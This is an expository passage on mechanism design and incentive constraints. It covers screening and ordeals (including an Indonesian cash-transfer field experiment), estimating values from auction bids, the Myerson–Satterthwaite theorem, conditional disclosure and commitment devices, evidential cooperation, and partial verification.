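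The restriction works because it hurts an impostor more than it hurts B. B is close to their preferred earnings, so reducing the limit from 4.21 to 3.6 lowers B's utility by only about 0.011. Person A, posing as B, would already be earning far less than they would like, so the same change would lower A's utility by about 0.074. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that some restriction of this kind always helps when the utility functions are well behaved, since the first small cut barely lowers the recipient's utility.

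The best scheme in the example achieves about half the gain that would be possible if the government could observe wages. Asking A and B to report their wages would not help, because the government would have to attach the same limit of 3.6 to the answer "my wage is 1".

The distortion falls on whichever type others want to imitate. Low-ability workers want to pass as able, so able workers get more education than they otherwise would. High earners want to pass as low earners, so low earners work less than they otherwise would. For the same reason, the phone company in the previous section sold light users only the small plan.

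A government can do better if it observes more than earnings. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a $5,000 transfer to people who report an income of $1,000. The intended recipients spend $2,000 of their $6,000 on basic housing. Some recipients are hiding another $9,000 and spend $4,000 on better housing. If the government replaces $2,000 of the cash with $2,000 worth of basic housing, the intended recipients lose nothing, but the impostors get housing they value at less than $2,000. Providing housing helps to identify the right people because the two groups would choose different housing. If demand for a good depended only on its price and on income the government could see, subsidising the good would add nothing to an income tax.

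### Ordeals

An *ordeal* is an action that burdens the person who takes it and directly benefits nobody. Eyal and Herlitz give examples from health care, where patients may have to wait a long time, travel or fill in forms to receive care. In *Strategic sorting*, Zeckhauser (2020) describes waiting time as the most common ordeal.

Nichols and Zeckhauser explain the logic with two people, one of whom would gain 100 units of utility from a benefit and the other only 10. An ordeal that reduces utility by 11 deters the second person and leaves the first with 89. If there is only one benefit to give, a lottery between the two would produce 55 on average, so the ordeal is better. But if the second person would gain 90, an ordeal would have to reduce utility by at least 90 to deter them. The first person would then keep no more than 10, and a lottery, which produces 95 on average, would be much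 better.

An ordeal works better still if it is less of a burden for the intended recipients than for others. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that requiring welfare recipients to do menial work may meet this condition, because the people most in need have few other ways to earn. They make a similar case for paying some medical bills only if the patient goes into hospital. The very sick would mostly choose hospital anyway, whereas others would find it a burden. Such a rule can go badly wrong in individual cases. They mention a girl with viral encephalitis who wanted to live at home but would have lost her public insurance by leaving hospital, until President Reagan had the rule waived for her.

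Making people wait for a good seems to favour poor people, since an hour of a low earner's time is worth less in wages. In the model of *Equitable screening* (2024), if two people value a good equally, the poorer one is more willing to wait for it, whereas charging a price favours the richer one. But the paper shows that waiting alone will almost never produce exactly the allocation the government considers fair, because a single instrument gives the government too few ways to adjust who gets what.

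### A field experiment in Indonesia

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested an ordeal in PKH, Indonesia's conditional cash transfer programme, which paid households an average of about $130 a year for six years and aimed to reach roughly the poorest 5%. The government could not observe what households consumed, so it predicted consumption from about 30 questions on things such as roofing material and motorbike ownership. The test was imprecise, so even the very poorest households rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, while some well above the cutoff had a 5–10% chance.

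When the programme expanded in 2011, the researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, the government followed its usual procedure of listing potentially poor households, interviewing them at home and enrolling those who passed the eligibility test. In the other, households had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the same test. Officials then visited most of those who passed to check their answers. Travel and waiting cost the average household the equivalent of $1.70.

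Poorer households were much more likely to take on this small burden. In the villages that required applications, 61% of households at the 5th percentile of consumption applied, compared with 39% in the middle, 21% at the 75th percentile and 10% at the 95th. Among the poorest 5%, 16% received benefits, compared with 7% under the usual procedure. Among the richer half, who should not have received anything, the figures were 1% and 2.5%.

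Beneficiaries in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than beneficiaries in the other villages. The difference falls to 11% and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis compares villages within the same area, but a larger sample of beneficiaries gave differences of 18–19% by both methods. The programme still did not reach most of the people it was meant for. About four in ten of the very poor did not apply, and 84% of the poorest 5% received nothing.

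Applying also gave the government information that its test lacked. Among households with similar assets, those with lower consumption were more likely to apply. Alatas and colleagues used their own survey to simulate testing every household, and found that the beneficiaries would still have been richer than those who applied and passed. Some better-off households would have passed a universal test but did not apply.

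The researchers attribute most of the sorting to the test itself, rather than to the traditional explanation that the rich value their time more. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6% chance of receiving benefits if it applied, so it had much less to gain from the trip. Single crossing still holds, but mainly because the expected benefit differs between households. Money alone does not explain why so many people stayed at home. A 3.6% chance of $780 over six years is worth about $28 before discounting, far more than the average cost of the trip. To match the actual application rates, the researchers have to include in their model a further dislike of applying, equivalent to about $8 on average.

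To test whether a larger ordeal would help more than a small one, the researchers also randomly varied the average distance to the registration site, from about 0.3 km to 1.8 km. The longer distance reduced the share of households that applied by about six percentage points but did not detectably change the mix of rich and poor applicants. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect on this mix.

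In the model, the extra distance might not help for two reasons. First, richer people may take a bus, so another kilometre adds little to their travel time, while poorer people have to walk it. Second, if many poor households are only just willing to apply and most of the rich have already dropped out, a longer trip mainly deters the poor, even if each kilometre is a greater burden for a rich person. Making the action harder therefore may not improve the sorting, even though single crossing ensures that some reward separates the types.

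Alatas and colleagues estimate that requiring applications would reduce the poverty gap by 29–41% more than the usual procedure on the same budget, after accounting for the costs to applicants, including those who got nothing.

### Comparing one ordeal with another

A good match between recipients and need is not enough to make an ordeal worthwhile. Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour (2024), in *Comparison of Screening Devices*, show this with an agency that can give $1 each to two thirds of the population. A third of people are poor, a third are middle-class and a third are rich. The agency counts a dollar's worth of benefit as 3 for a poor person, 1 for a middle-class person and 0 for a rich person. It can choose between two ordeals, A and B, and make either one as long as it likes. With the small number in their example set at 0.01, the costs per unit of length are as follows:

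| Group | Weight | Cost of ordeal A | Cost of ordeal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Middle-class | 1 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Rich | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordeal A can target perfectly. At a length of 1, it imposes a burden on the rich equivalent to a full dollar, so they stay away and the money goes to the poor and the middle class. But to get a dollar, the poor bear a burden equivalent to 98 cents, and the middle class 99 cents. Total welfare is about 0.02, compared with 0.89 if the money were handed out at random.

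Ordeal B selects the wrong people. At a length of one half, it deters the middle class and lets in the rich. But the poor get their dollar at a cost of half a cent, and total welfare is 0.995. This is below the 1.33 that the agency could achieve if it knew each person's class, but much better than the result of ordeal A or a lottery.

Yang and colleagues call the net benefit that recipients keep *rent provision*, and they show that it depends on how widely people differ in the ratio of the benefit's value to the ordeal's burden. Similarly, in Spence's example, able workers keep more of the higher wage if education is much less burdensome for them than for others. Reducing an ordeal's burden by the same percentage for everyone leaves recipients no better off, because the agency has to make the ordeal longer to keep out the same people.

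Combining ordeals may not help either. Yang and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, adding a worse ordeal to a better one gains nothing, whether people must do both or can choose between them. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) studies a setting with several kinds of goods, where burdensome requirements can steer people towards the goods that suit them as well as determine who gets anything at all.

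### Reading values back from bids

If each type chooses a different action, an observer can work backwards from the action to the type. In a first-price auction this requires knowing what the bidder was up against. Let G(b) be the probability that the rival bids less than b, and let g(b) be the density of the rival's bids at b. A bidder with value v who bids b expects to gain (v − b)G(b). Raising the bid slightly improves the chance of winning, which adds (v − b)g(b) per unit, but it also raises the price, which subtracts G(b). At the best bid the two effects cancel, so

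v = b + G(b)/g(b).

In the running example, bids are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula gives v = 2b. A bid of 0.3 therefore implies a value of 0.6, which is correct because everyone bids half their value.

The same bid can imply a different value in another market. Suppose rivals tend to bid higher, with G(b) = 4b² for bids between 0 and 0.5. Then G(b)/g(b) is b/2, and a bid of 0.3 implies a value of only 0.45, because the bidder shades less when competition is tougher.

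Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, turned this into a way of estimating values from real auctions. A researcher first estimates G and g from the bids in many similar auctions, then applies the formula to each bid and uses the resulting values to estimate how values are distributed. With N bidders instead of two, the second term becomes G(b)/((N − 1)g(b)). The researcher needs only the bids and the number of bidders, and doesn't have to assume a particular form for the distribution of values, such as uniform or normal.

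Higher bids should come from higher values, but the raw estimates sometimes violate this order by chance. Other researchers have refined the method by imposing the order. *Monotonicity-Constrained Nonparametric Estimation and Inference for First-Price Auctions* (Ma, Marmer and colleagues, 2019) does this and gets more precise estimates in large samples. Luo and Wan also use this restriction and apply their version to California highway contracts. The textbook chapter *Estimating Auction Models* applies the original method to timber auctions.

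The formula is the bidder's incentive constraint rearranged, so it relies on the assumptions that bidders choose their best bids and care only about their average gain. Suppose instead that both bidders dislike risk and value a gain of x at √x. With values uniform between 0 and 1, they bid two thirds of their value, because they accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. A bidder with value 0.6 then bids 0.4, and the formula wrongly gives a value of 0.8.

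The inversion fails when several types choose the same action, which economists call *pooling*. Suppose bidders can bid only 0 or 0.25, and a coin toss settles ties. In equilibrium, bidders with values below one third bid 0 and those with values above it bid 0.25. Every bidder is still making their best choice, but a bid of 0.25 shows only that the value is between one third and 1. The formula can't be applied because the bids fall on just two points and so have no density g. Bidders with values below a minimum price also pool, because they all stay out. In Spence's market with one average wage, nobody gets an education, so employers learn nothing about ability.

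Pooling can also occur when the action varies continuously, if people differ in more than one way. Suppose someone values a benefit at 100 and loses 2 for every hour spent waiting, and someone else values it at 50 and loses 1 per hour. Both will wait up to 50 hours, and they will make the same choice from any menu of benefits and waiting times. Their behaviour reveals only the ratio of the benefit's value to the loss per hour, so an agency that wants to favour the one who values the benefit more, or the one who is poorer, needs another way to tell them apart.

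## When does observation remove the incentive constraint altogether?

An agency that could see people's circumstances directly could decide what each person should get without using waiting times or earnings limits, because nobody could gain by posing as someone else. In the sorting schemes of the previous section, the designer sees only an action and infers the type from it, so each type still has to prefer its own action to those of the other types. This requirement disappears only if the designer or the participants have something more than an observable action.

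### Seeing the type as well as the action

Myerson's *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982) deals with people who have private information and also make private decisions, such as how hard to work. A mediator asks each person for their type and then recommends an action. Let m(r) be the action recommended after report r. Let U(r, a, t) be what a person of type t expects from reporting r and then taking action a, while everyone else is honest and obedient. The plan is incentive compatible if

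U(t, m(t), t) ≥ U(r, a, t) for every t, every r and every available action a.

If the recommendation also depends on other people's reports, a stands for a way of responding to it. The inequality covers lying, disobeying and doing both at once. Checking for lies and disobedience separately would not be enough, because a fast driver might want the cheap insurance policy meant for slow drivers only if they can also ignore its speed limit.

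Suppose the designer can see the action and punish any departure from the recommendation. A person who reports r then has to take m(r), and the inequality shrinks to

U(t, m(t), t) ≥ U(r, m(r), t).

This is the truth-telling constraint again. When the designer observes the action, people no longer need an incentive to obey, but they still need one to report honestly. If the designer sees the type but not the action, r must equal t, and only the obedience constraint remains. If the designer sees both and can enforce the action, the two sides of the inequality are identical, so it always holds.

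A homeowner who hires a contractor faces the same limit. The repair is worth $2,000 to the owner, and it costs the contractor either $200 or $600, with equal probability. The owner can inspect the work and pays only if it is complete. If the owner also knows the contractor's cost, they pay exactly that, or $400 on average. If not, a contractor whose cost is $200 will claim it is $600, and the owner does best to offer $600 in either case. Inspection ensures that the contractor does the work, but it doesn't help the owner lower the price.

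In the running example, the seller sees both bids and can hold bidders to them, yet the best auction earns only 5/12 on average. To earn 2/3, the seller would have to see the bidders' values.

The participation constraint still applies here, since the seller cannot make anyone pay more than the item is worth to them. A government that can compel people doesn't face that limit either. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's two-person tax example, a government that could observe wages would tax the more productive person so heavily that they ended up worse off than the other. Private information protects that person, just as it gives bidders a share of the gains from the auction. Both the more productive person and the bidders therefore have good reason to keep the designer from learning their type.

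### Rules that no report can change

A designer can also avoid the truth-telling constraint by ignoring reports. Suppose the seller gives the item away by tossing a coin. Each bidder wins with probability one half whatever they report, so U(r, m(r), t) is the same for every r. Every report is optimal, including the true one. The constraint therefore holds with equality and does not restrict the rule.

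The price is that the item often goes to the wrong person. The winner of the coin toss values it at 1/2 on average, compared with 2/3 if it always goes to the bidder with the higher value. The loss does not fall on the bidders, however:

| Rule | Average value to the winner | Seller's revenue | Each bidder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller sees the values | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| First-price or second-price auction | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
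| Second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Free lottery | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

(The first column counts an unsold item as worth zero.) Bidders prefer the free lottery to the auction whatever their value. A bidder with value 0.6 expects to gain 0.30 from the lottery and 0.18 from the auction. The auction gives the item to the bidder who values it most, but bidders pay more than they gain from that better allocation.

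A designer who knows the prior can do better than a coin toss when the bidders are known to differ. Suppose the first bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 2. Always giving the item to the second bidder produces an average value of 1, compared with about 1.08 from always giving it to the bidder who values it most. This rule requires no reports and loses only about 8% of the possible value. Public facts that people cannot alter, such as their date of birth, can improve a rule in the same way. How well this works depends on how much of the variation in people's types those facts explain.

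These rules can still violate the participation constraint. Suppose the two housemates from the first section agree to repaint the room every five years and split the $300 cost equally. Neither can change the outcome by overstating or understating how much they value the painted room. But a housemate who values it at $50 still has to pay $150, and would rather not take part.

Ignoring the answers also makes them useless for any other purpose. If every report is equally good for the person making it, honest reporting and random answering are both equilibria. A designer who collected these reports to plan next year's rule would have no grounds for trusting them (and if people knew about the plan, their reports would start to matter to them).

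A designer can sometimes use a person's report without giving that person a stake in the result, as with the flat-wage manager in the first section. A seller cannot do this with bidders, because they want the item.

### Information that comes out later

Some private information later becomes public. A supplier may know months before anyone else whether a new component will be ready, but eventually everyone can see what the supplier delivers. The parties can therefore sign a contract whose terms depend on facts that will be known by the time they carry it out.

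De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, analyse negotiations of this sort. In their example, a laptop manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new, and a chip supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have either. The joint profit depends on the combination, because a new chip is wasted on old components and an old chip fits badly with new ones. The manufacturer cares only about average profit, while the supplier dislikes risk and values a payment of x at √x. The last two columns show what the supplier would receive under two possible contracts, in millions of dollars:

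| Components | Chip | Joint profit | Supplier gets a third of profit | Supplier's pay depends on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old | New | 12 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New | Old | 9 | 3 | 3.5 |
| New | New | 15 | 5 | 4.5 |

The Nash bargaining solution, a standard theory of bargaining, gives the supplier a third of the profit if the parties already know everything. When they sign the contract, however, the supplier does not know which components the manufacturer will use, so its payment is uncertain. With an old chip, for example, it will receive either $4 million or $3 million. Paying according to the chip gives it $3.5 million for certain. The manufacturer expects to keep $8 million under both contracts, whichever components it has, so paying according to the chip helps the supplier at no cost to the manufacturer.

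If the second contract based the supplier's pay on what it said about its chip, a supplier with an old chip would say "new" and collect an extra $1 million. It cannot do this under the actual contract, because everyone can see the chip before any money changes hands. De Clippel and colleagues can therefore leave out the truth-telling constraints, though they note that these constraints return if the information never becomes public.

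Even without the constraints, the parties must still agree on how to divide the profit. A third contract, which pays the supplier $4 million in every case, also protects it from risk. In the bargaining game that de Clippel and colleagues study, each side proposes a contract and then decides whether to insist on it, at some risk that the talks break down. As this risk shrinks, the only efficient agreement the parties can approach in the example is the one that pays more for the new chip. Private information still affects the talks because a proposal may reveal something about the party that makes it. But a party can propose terms that the other side would accept whatever the truth is, which limits the harm if the other side is suspicious of the proposal.

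A contract like this requires a fact that comes to light in time and that a court or other enforcer can check. The chip meets this condition, but the value of a painted room to a housemate probably never will.

### When both sides keep their secrets

In Myerson's trading example, the mediator had to give up some worthwhile trades to get the traders to report their values honestly. If those values became public before payment, the mediator could always set the price halfway between them and would not have to give up any worthwhile trades.

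In 1983 Myerson and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that losses of this kind are very general. Suppose a buyer's value and a seller's value are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no mechanism then has an equilibrium in which trade happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, both sides are willing to take part, and nobody outside has to contribute money.

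The reason is easiest to see when both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. As in the auctions earlier, the truth-telling constraints then fix the buyer's expected gain at v²/2, plus whatever a buyer with value 0 receives. The participation constraint means that amount can't be negative, so buyers must gain at least 1/6 on average. By the same argument, a seller with value c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the two sides must gain at least 1/3 on average, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so someone else would have to pay in at least another 1/6 to make honesty worthwhile for both.

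Without that subsidy, the best mechanism for these values lets the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain from trade is then 9/64, or about 0.141, instead of 0.167. By the revelation principle, no other procedure that relies on bids and claims can do better.

Under the halfway price, if the seller reports honestly and a buyer with value v reports r, the buyer's expected gain is vr − 3r²/4. This is largest at r = 2v/3, so a buyer who can choose what to report will understate their value by a third. Understating is impossible if the buyer can only show the true value or keep silent.

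### Disclosure on conditions

Even when parties can prove their types before trading, disclosure can be dangerous because the other side may use the information for something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries in a territorial dispute. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let in inspectors, but they would also discover the location of a weak point in its defences.

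This can lead to war, as in this invented example. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so it will accept any share of at least 0.7 if strong, or 0.1 if weak. If country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that its opponent is strong, it does best to offer 0.1 and risk a war. A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength. But suppose country 1, once it knew the weak point, would launch a sneak attack that reduced country 2's payoff by another 0.3. Country 2 would then get 0.4 after an inspection but 0.7 from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out.

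Both countries would be better off if country 2 could open its bases only to an opponent that had committed not to attack. They could then agree, for example, that country 2 gets 0.8 if the inspection shows it to be strong and 0.1 if it shows it to be weak. When country 2 is strong, each country gets 0.1 more than it would from war. This agreement is not incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong if a claim were enough to raise its share from 0.1 to 0.8.

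DiGiovanni and Clifton build such conditions into *commitment devices*, which choose a party's action after examining the devices the other parties have chosen. Celik and Peters recount in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Moshe Tennenholtz made this idea precise in 2004 with a game between computer programs that can condition their actions on one another. For example, a program might cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and refuse otherwise. If both sides submit this program, neither gains by switching to a different one. Later work, including a 2013 paper by Françoise Forges, extended the idea to parties with private information.

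Forges's result is a *folk theorem*, a theorem that a very wide range of agreements can be equilibria when the parties can punish departures. Every type must get at least as much from the agreement as it could get while the others were punishing it, and the punishment must work without the others knowing its type. The agreement must also be incentive compatible, because parties in Forges's model can only claim to be a certain type.

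DiGiovanni and Clifton drop the last requirement by letting the devices disclose types as well as choose actions. In their proof, each device checks all the others. If they are the agreed devices, it discloses its owner's true type and takes the agreed action. If one party has submitted something else, the remaining devices share their owners' types with one another, reveal nothing to the deviator, and carry out the punishment. This secrecy is necessary because the punishment may not hurt a deviator who knows the other parties' types.

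A type that prefers another type's treatment now cannot get it, because the other devices act on the disclosed type, which is always true, and a party that refuses to disclose is punished. So the agreement only has to be feasible and better for every type than the punishment. For example, the buyer and seller with values between 0 and 1 can agree to disclose their values and trade at the price halfway between them whenever the buyer's is higher. The punishment is not trading. This agreement achieves the full expected gains from trade of 1/6, which the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows is impossible for parties who can only make claims about their values.

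The devices work only if each party can prove its type and cannot fake the proof. The parties must also see one another's commitments and be certain that nobody can back out. If the agreement involves chance, they need a shared random signal that everyone trusts. Devices that recognise only exact copies are also fragile, because two parties who want the same agreement but wrote slightly different devices would punish each other.

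DiGiovanni and Clifton offer a partial remedy for this fragility. Their programs simulate the other side and cooperate if it discloses and cooperates with them, whatever its code looks like. Each program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking further, which stops the programs from simulating each other forever. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the game's highest payoff, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

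There are practical obstacles too. A party has to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour without exposing private information stored in the same code. The parties also have to settle on one of many possible agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an ideal for cooperation between future AI systems and acknowledge that current systems and human institutions lack the necessary abilities, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit still applies to ordinary bargaining.

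### Cooperation without messages

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, goes further and removes communication. The paper models a universe large enough to contain many civilisations that can never contact or affect one another. They have different values, but each cares somewhat about what happens elsewhere. If a civilisation reasons much like others, its decision to cooperate is evidence that they will too. Under *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the action they would be most pleased to learn they had taken, so this evidence is a reason to cooperate.

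A type in this model consists of a civilisation's values and circumstances. Nobody reports their type or shows proof of it, and no designer observes anything. All that the participants have is a common prior over types and a shared belief about how everyone's actions go together. Written for two participants, the expected utility of action a for type t is

Σ p(t′ | t) Σ s(a′ | a, t, t′) u(a, a′, t, t′),

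where p(t′ | t) is the probability that the other participant has type t′, and s(a′ | a, t, t′) is the probability that they take action a′ given that the first participant takes a. The sums run over the other's possible types and actions. In an ordinary Bayes–Nash equilibrium, a participant who considers a different action holds the other's behaviour fixed, so s does not depend on a. In a *dependency equilibrium*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that Treutlein extends to private information, it may. Every action that people actually take must have the highest expected utility after allowing for what it indicates about everyone else.

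Treutlein's version of the prisoner's dilemma, which has two equally likely types, illustrates the difference. Each participant can either cooperate, giving 2 units of utility to everyone including themselves, or favour their own type, giving 3 units to everyone of that type including themselves and nothing to the other type. In the only Bayes–Nash equilibrium, everyone favours their own type. With ten other participants, each then expects 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18. If everyone cooperates, each gets 2 + 10 × 2 = 22, and this is a dependency equilibrium if people believe that either everyone will cooperate or no one will. With only one other participant, cooperating yields 4 and favouring one's own type yields 4.5, so even people with this belief favour their own type.

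The example is a case of a general theorem. Treutlein proves that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it assigns one definite action to each type and leaves every type at least as well off as some Bayes–Nash equilibrium does. The proof constructs a belief under which people are almost certain that everyone will follow the plan, but leave a tiny probability that everyone will play the Bayes–Nash equilibrium instead. Someone who considers departing from the plan has to conclude that the others are playing that equilibrium. No reply to their actions gives more than the equilibrium does, and the plan gives at least as much as the equilibrium.

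This changes the test a plan has to pass. The usual constraint compares what type t gets under the plan with what it would get by acting like type r, while Treutlein's condition compares it with what the same type gets in the Bayes–Nash equilibrium. If no type loses, it does not matter whether one type would like to act as another does while everyone else keeps to the plan. The Bayes–Nash equilibrium has the same role as punishment in DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof, except that nobody has to carry it out. It only has to be what players would infer from their own departure from the plan.

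The gains can be substantial. In a symmetric example with two equally common types and a very large number of participants, each participant can help both types, but with diminishing returns to helping either. If everyone helps only their own type, each type gets 1/2. If everyone divides their effort equally, each type gets √2/2, or about 0.71, which is 41% more. The gain shrinks quickly when participants expect others to be like themselves. If each thinks any other has a 75% chance of sharing their type, the best compromise that benefits both types equally raises utility by only about 5%.

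Treutlein's theorem also allows any plan that leaves nobody worse off than the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, so participants cannot use it to predict which plan the others have in mind. Treutlein suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution because it follows from a few plausible principles, but participants who cannot communicate cannot confirm that the others have chosen it.

Treutlein also has doubts about two of the model's assumptions. The first is that everyone shares a common prior over types, even though they live in places that can never exchange information. Relaxing this assumption might only reduce the gains, or it might "completely break the analysis". The second is that participants share the same beliefs about how others will act, which Treutlein considers too restrictive unless something like repeated contact or mutual simulation aligns those beliefs.

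Most of all, the result depends on the link between people's choices. Under *causal decision theory* in its standard form, people should consider only what their action causes, and one civilisation's choice causes nothing in another. Someone who accepts this view will favour their own type in the prisoner's dilemma however many others there are. Evidential reasoners will do the same if the choices are in fact independent. Treutlein proves that when one participant's action gives no evidence about the others' actions, every dependency equilibrium is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, and the ordinary incentive constraints apply again in full.

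## What if some types cannot take some actions?

The traders and countries in the previous section could prove exactly which type they were, but most evidence proves less. A bank statement shows that someone has at least a certain sum, but doesn't rule out other accounts. A customer in an online market can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. Economists call it *partial verification* when each type can pass for some other types but not all.

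Partial verification helps the designer, who doesn't have to deter people from actions they cannot take. But the simple form of the revelation principle no longer holds, because some outcomes are possible only under rules that lead people to misreport their types.

### A rule that relies on exaggeration

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont gave the standard example in 1986, and Strausz (2017) works through it in full in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*. One person has one of three types and sends one message. All three types prefer outcome b to outcome a.

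| Type | Messages this type can send | Outcome the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1" or "2" | a |
| 2 | "2" or "3" | b |
| 3 | "3" | b |

To produce the desired outcomes from honest reports, the rule has to give a for "1" and b for "2" and "3". But then type 1 says "2" and gets b. Suppose instead that the rule gives b only for "3". Type 1 cannot say "3", so it gets a. Types 2 and 3 both say "3" and get b. The designer gets the outcomes it wanted, but only because type 2 misreports.

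*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) describes a pattern in which each type except the top one can make itself look only slightly better than it is. Suppose a university wants to admit applicants at levels 2 and 3, and coaching can raise an applicant's exam result by one level. If the pass mark is 2, coached applicants from level 1 get in. If the pass mark is 3, applicants at level 2 take the coaching and pass, but those at level 1 fail even with coaching.

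The earlier proof of the revelation principle fails here because it assumed that any type t could take another type r's equilibrium action s(r). In the example, type 1 would like to copy type 2 but cannot do so in the original mechanism, because type 2's equilibrium action is to say "3" and type 1 cannot say "3". In the direct mechanism, type 1 can copy type 2 by reporting "2".

Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* rules this out. Let M(t) be the set of messages that type t can send, including the true one. The condition is that

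if r is in M(t) and x is in M(r), then x is in M(t).

In words, if t can pass for r, and r can pass for x, then t can pass for x. The proof then works again, because if t can report r, t could also have sent whatever message r sent in the original equilibrium, and would not have gained by it. Arrival times meet the condition, since someone who can pretend to be an hour late can also pretend to be two hours late. The condition fails when people can only exaggerate slightly, because two small exaggerations can add up to one that is too large. Zhang and colleagues note that when the designer deals with one person and cannot use payments, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so whenever it fails, some goal is achievable only with false reports.

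Payments can sometimes make types willing to report honestly instead. In Strausz's version of the example, type 1 values a at 10 and b at 15. If these are sums of money, the designer can make type 1 willing to be honest by paying 5 to anyone who says "1", and nobody else can claim the payment. However, the designer has to pay 5 every time it meets type 1, whereas the rule that relies on exaggeration requires no payment.

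### Bids that only some bidders can make

Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, give an example in which false reports raise a seller's revenue. A single bidder has a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The bidder can always bid up to 1, but can bid above 1 only if their value is below 2/3. The seller gives the bidder the item for any positive bid, and charges 1/3 if the bid is above 1 and 2/3 if it is not.

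| Bidder's value | Best bid | Price paid | Contribution to average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Above 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Above 2/3 | Positive, up to 1 | 2/3 | 2/9 |

Average revenue is 1/3. The best truthful sale is a fixed price of 1/2, which half of bidders accept, so its average revenue is 1/4. A simple truthful mechanism cannot use the limit on bids, because honest bids lie between 0 and 1 and every bidder can make any bid in that range.

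A bid above 1 proves that the bidder belongs to the group with lower values, so the seller can safely offer that group a discount. The seller would also earn 1/3 if it could see each bidder's group and set the best price for each group.

Ho and colleagues also construct a two-bidder version that earns 0.472, compared with 0.417 for the best truthful auction. Bidders with lower values can again bid higher. The highest bidder wins and pays 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, with a lower price for a higher bid, so the item often goes to the bidder who values it less. With the same prices and limits, average revenue would rise to 0.536 if the bidder facing the higher price won instead.

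The effect of a limit depends heavily on which bidders face it. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), from which Ho and colleagues took their idea, studies limits that restrict high-value bidders no more than low-value ones and put no hard cap on spending. For example, some bidders cannot bid above their value, and others cannot accept any risk of a loss. The revelation principle fails in these cases too, but Berzack and colleagues prove that a truthful auction still maximizes revenue. In the example from Ho and colleagues, the bidders with the highest values face the tightest limit, which is unusual in an auction. Student and pensioner discounts are a more familiar case, because mainly low-value buyers hold the card that proves they qualify.

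A seller who wants the bidders to gain as much as possible can exploit even ordinary limits on what bidders can do. Suppose three bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, and none can accept any risk of a loss. Without that limit, the best truthful rule is to give the item away at random, for an average total gain of 0.5. Berzack and colleagues give it to the highest bidder, who pays their full bid with a small probability and otherwise pays nothing. That probability is a tenth of the ratio of the second-highest bid to the highest, so the winner pays a tenth of the second-highest bid on average. The average total gain is then 0.7, which is the winner's average value of 0.75 minus the average payment of 0.05. The low average payment would lead unconstrained bidders to overbid, but these bidders don't because they might have to pay more than the item is worth to them.

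### When lying is possible but costly

Often a person can pass for another type, but only at a price. In Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, a thesis that grew out of work with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, a buyer inspects a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten. The seller knows which it is and can improve its appearance with dyes and scents. The buyer wants to accept fresh and decent crates and reject rotten ones. Acceptance is worth 20 to the seller, and changing a crate's appearance costs the following:

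| Actual crate | Looks fresh | Looks decent | Looks rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

If the buyer accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, the seller will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and make a net gain of 10. The buyer should accept only crates that look fresh. The seller will then spend 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, but won't spend 30 to make a rotten one look fresh, since the sale brings in only 20. The buyer makes the right decision every time, although sellers of decent crates waste 10 on dye.

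This differs from Spence's education market, where no level of education was the "honest" one for a given type. Here each crate has a true appearance that costs nothing to show, so the question of whether honesty is enough makes sense. Write c(x, t) for the cost to type t of passing for type x. Kephart shows that if the designer can adjust payments, honest mechanisms can achieve everything that dishonest ones can whenever

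c(x, t) ≤ c(r, t) + c(x, r) for all types t, r and x.

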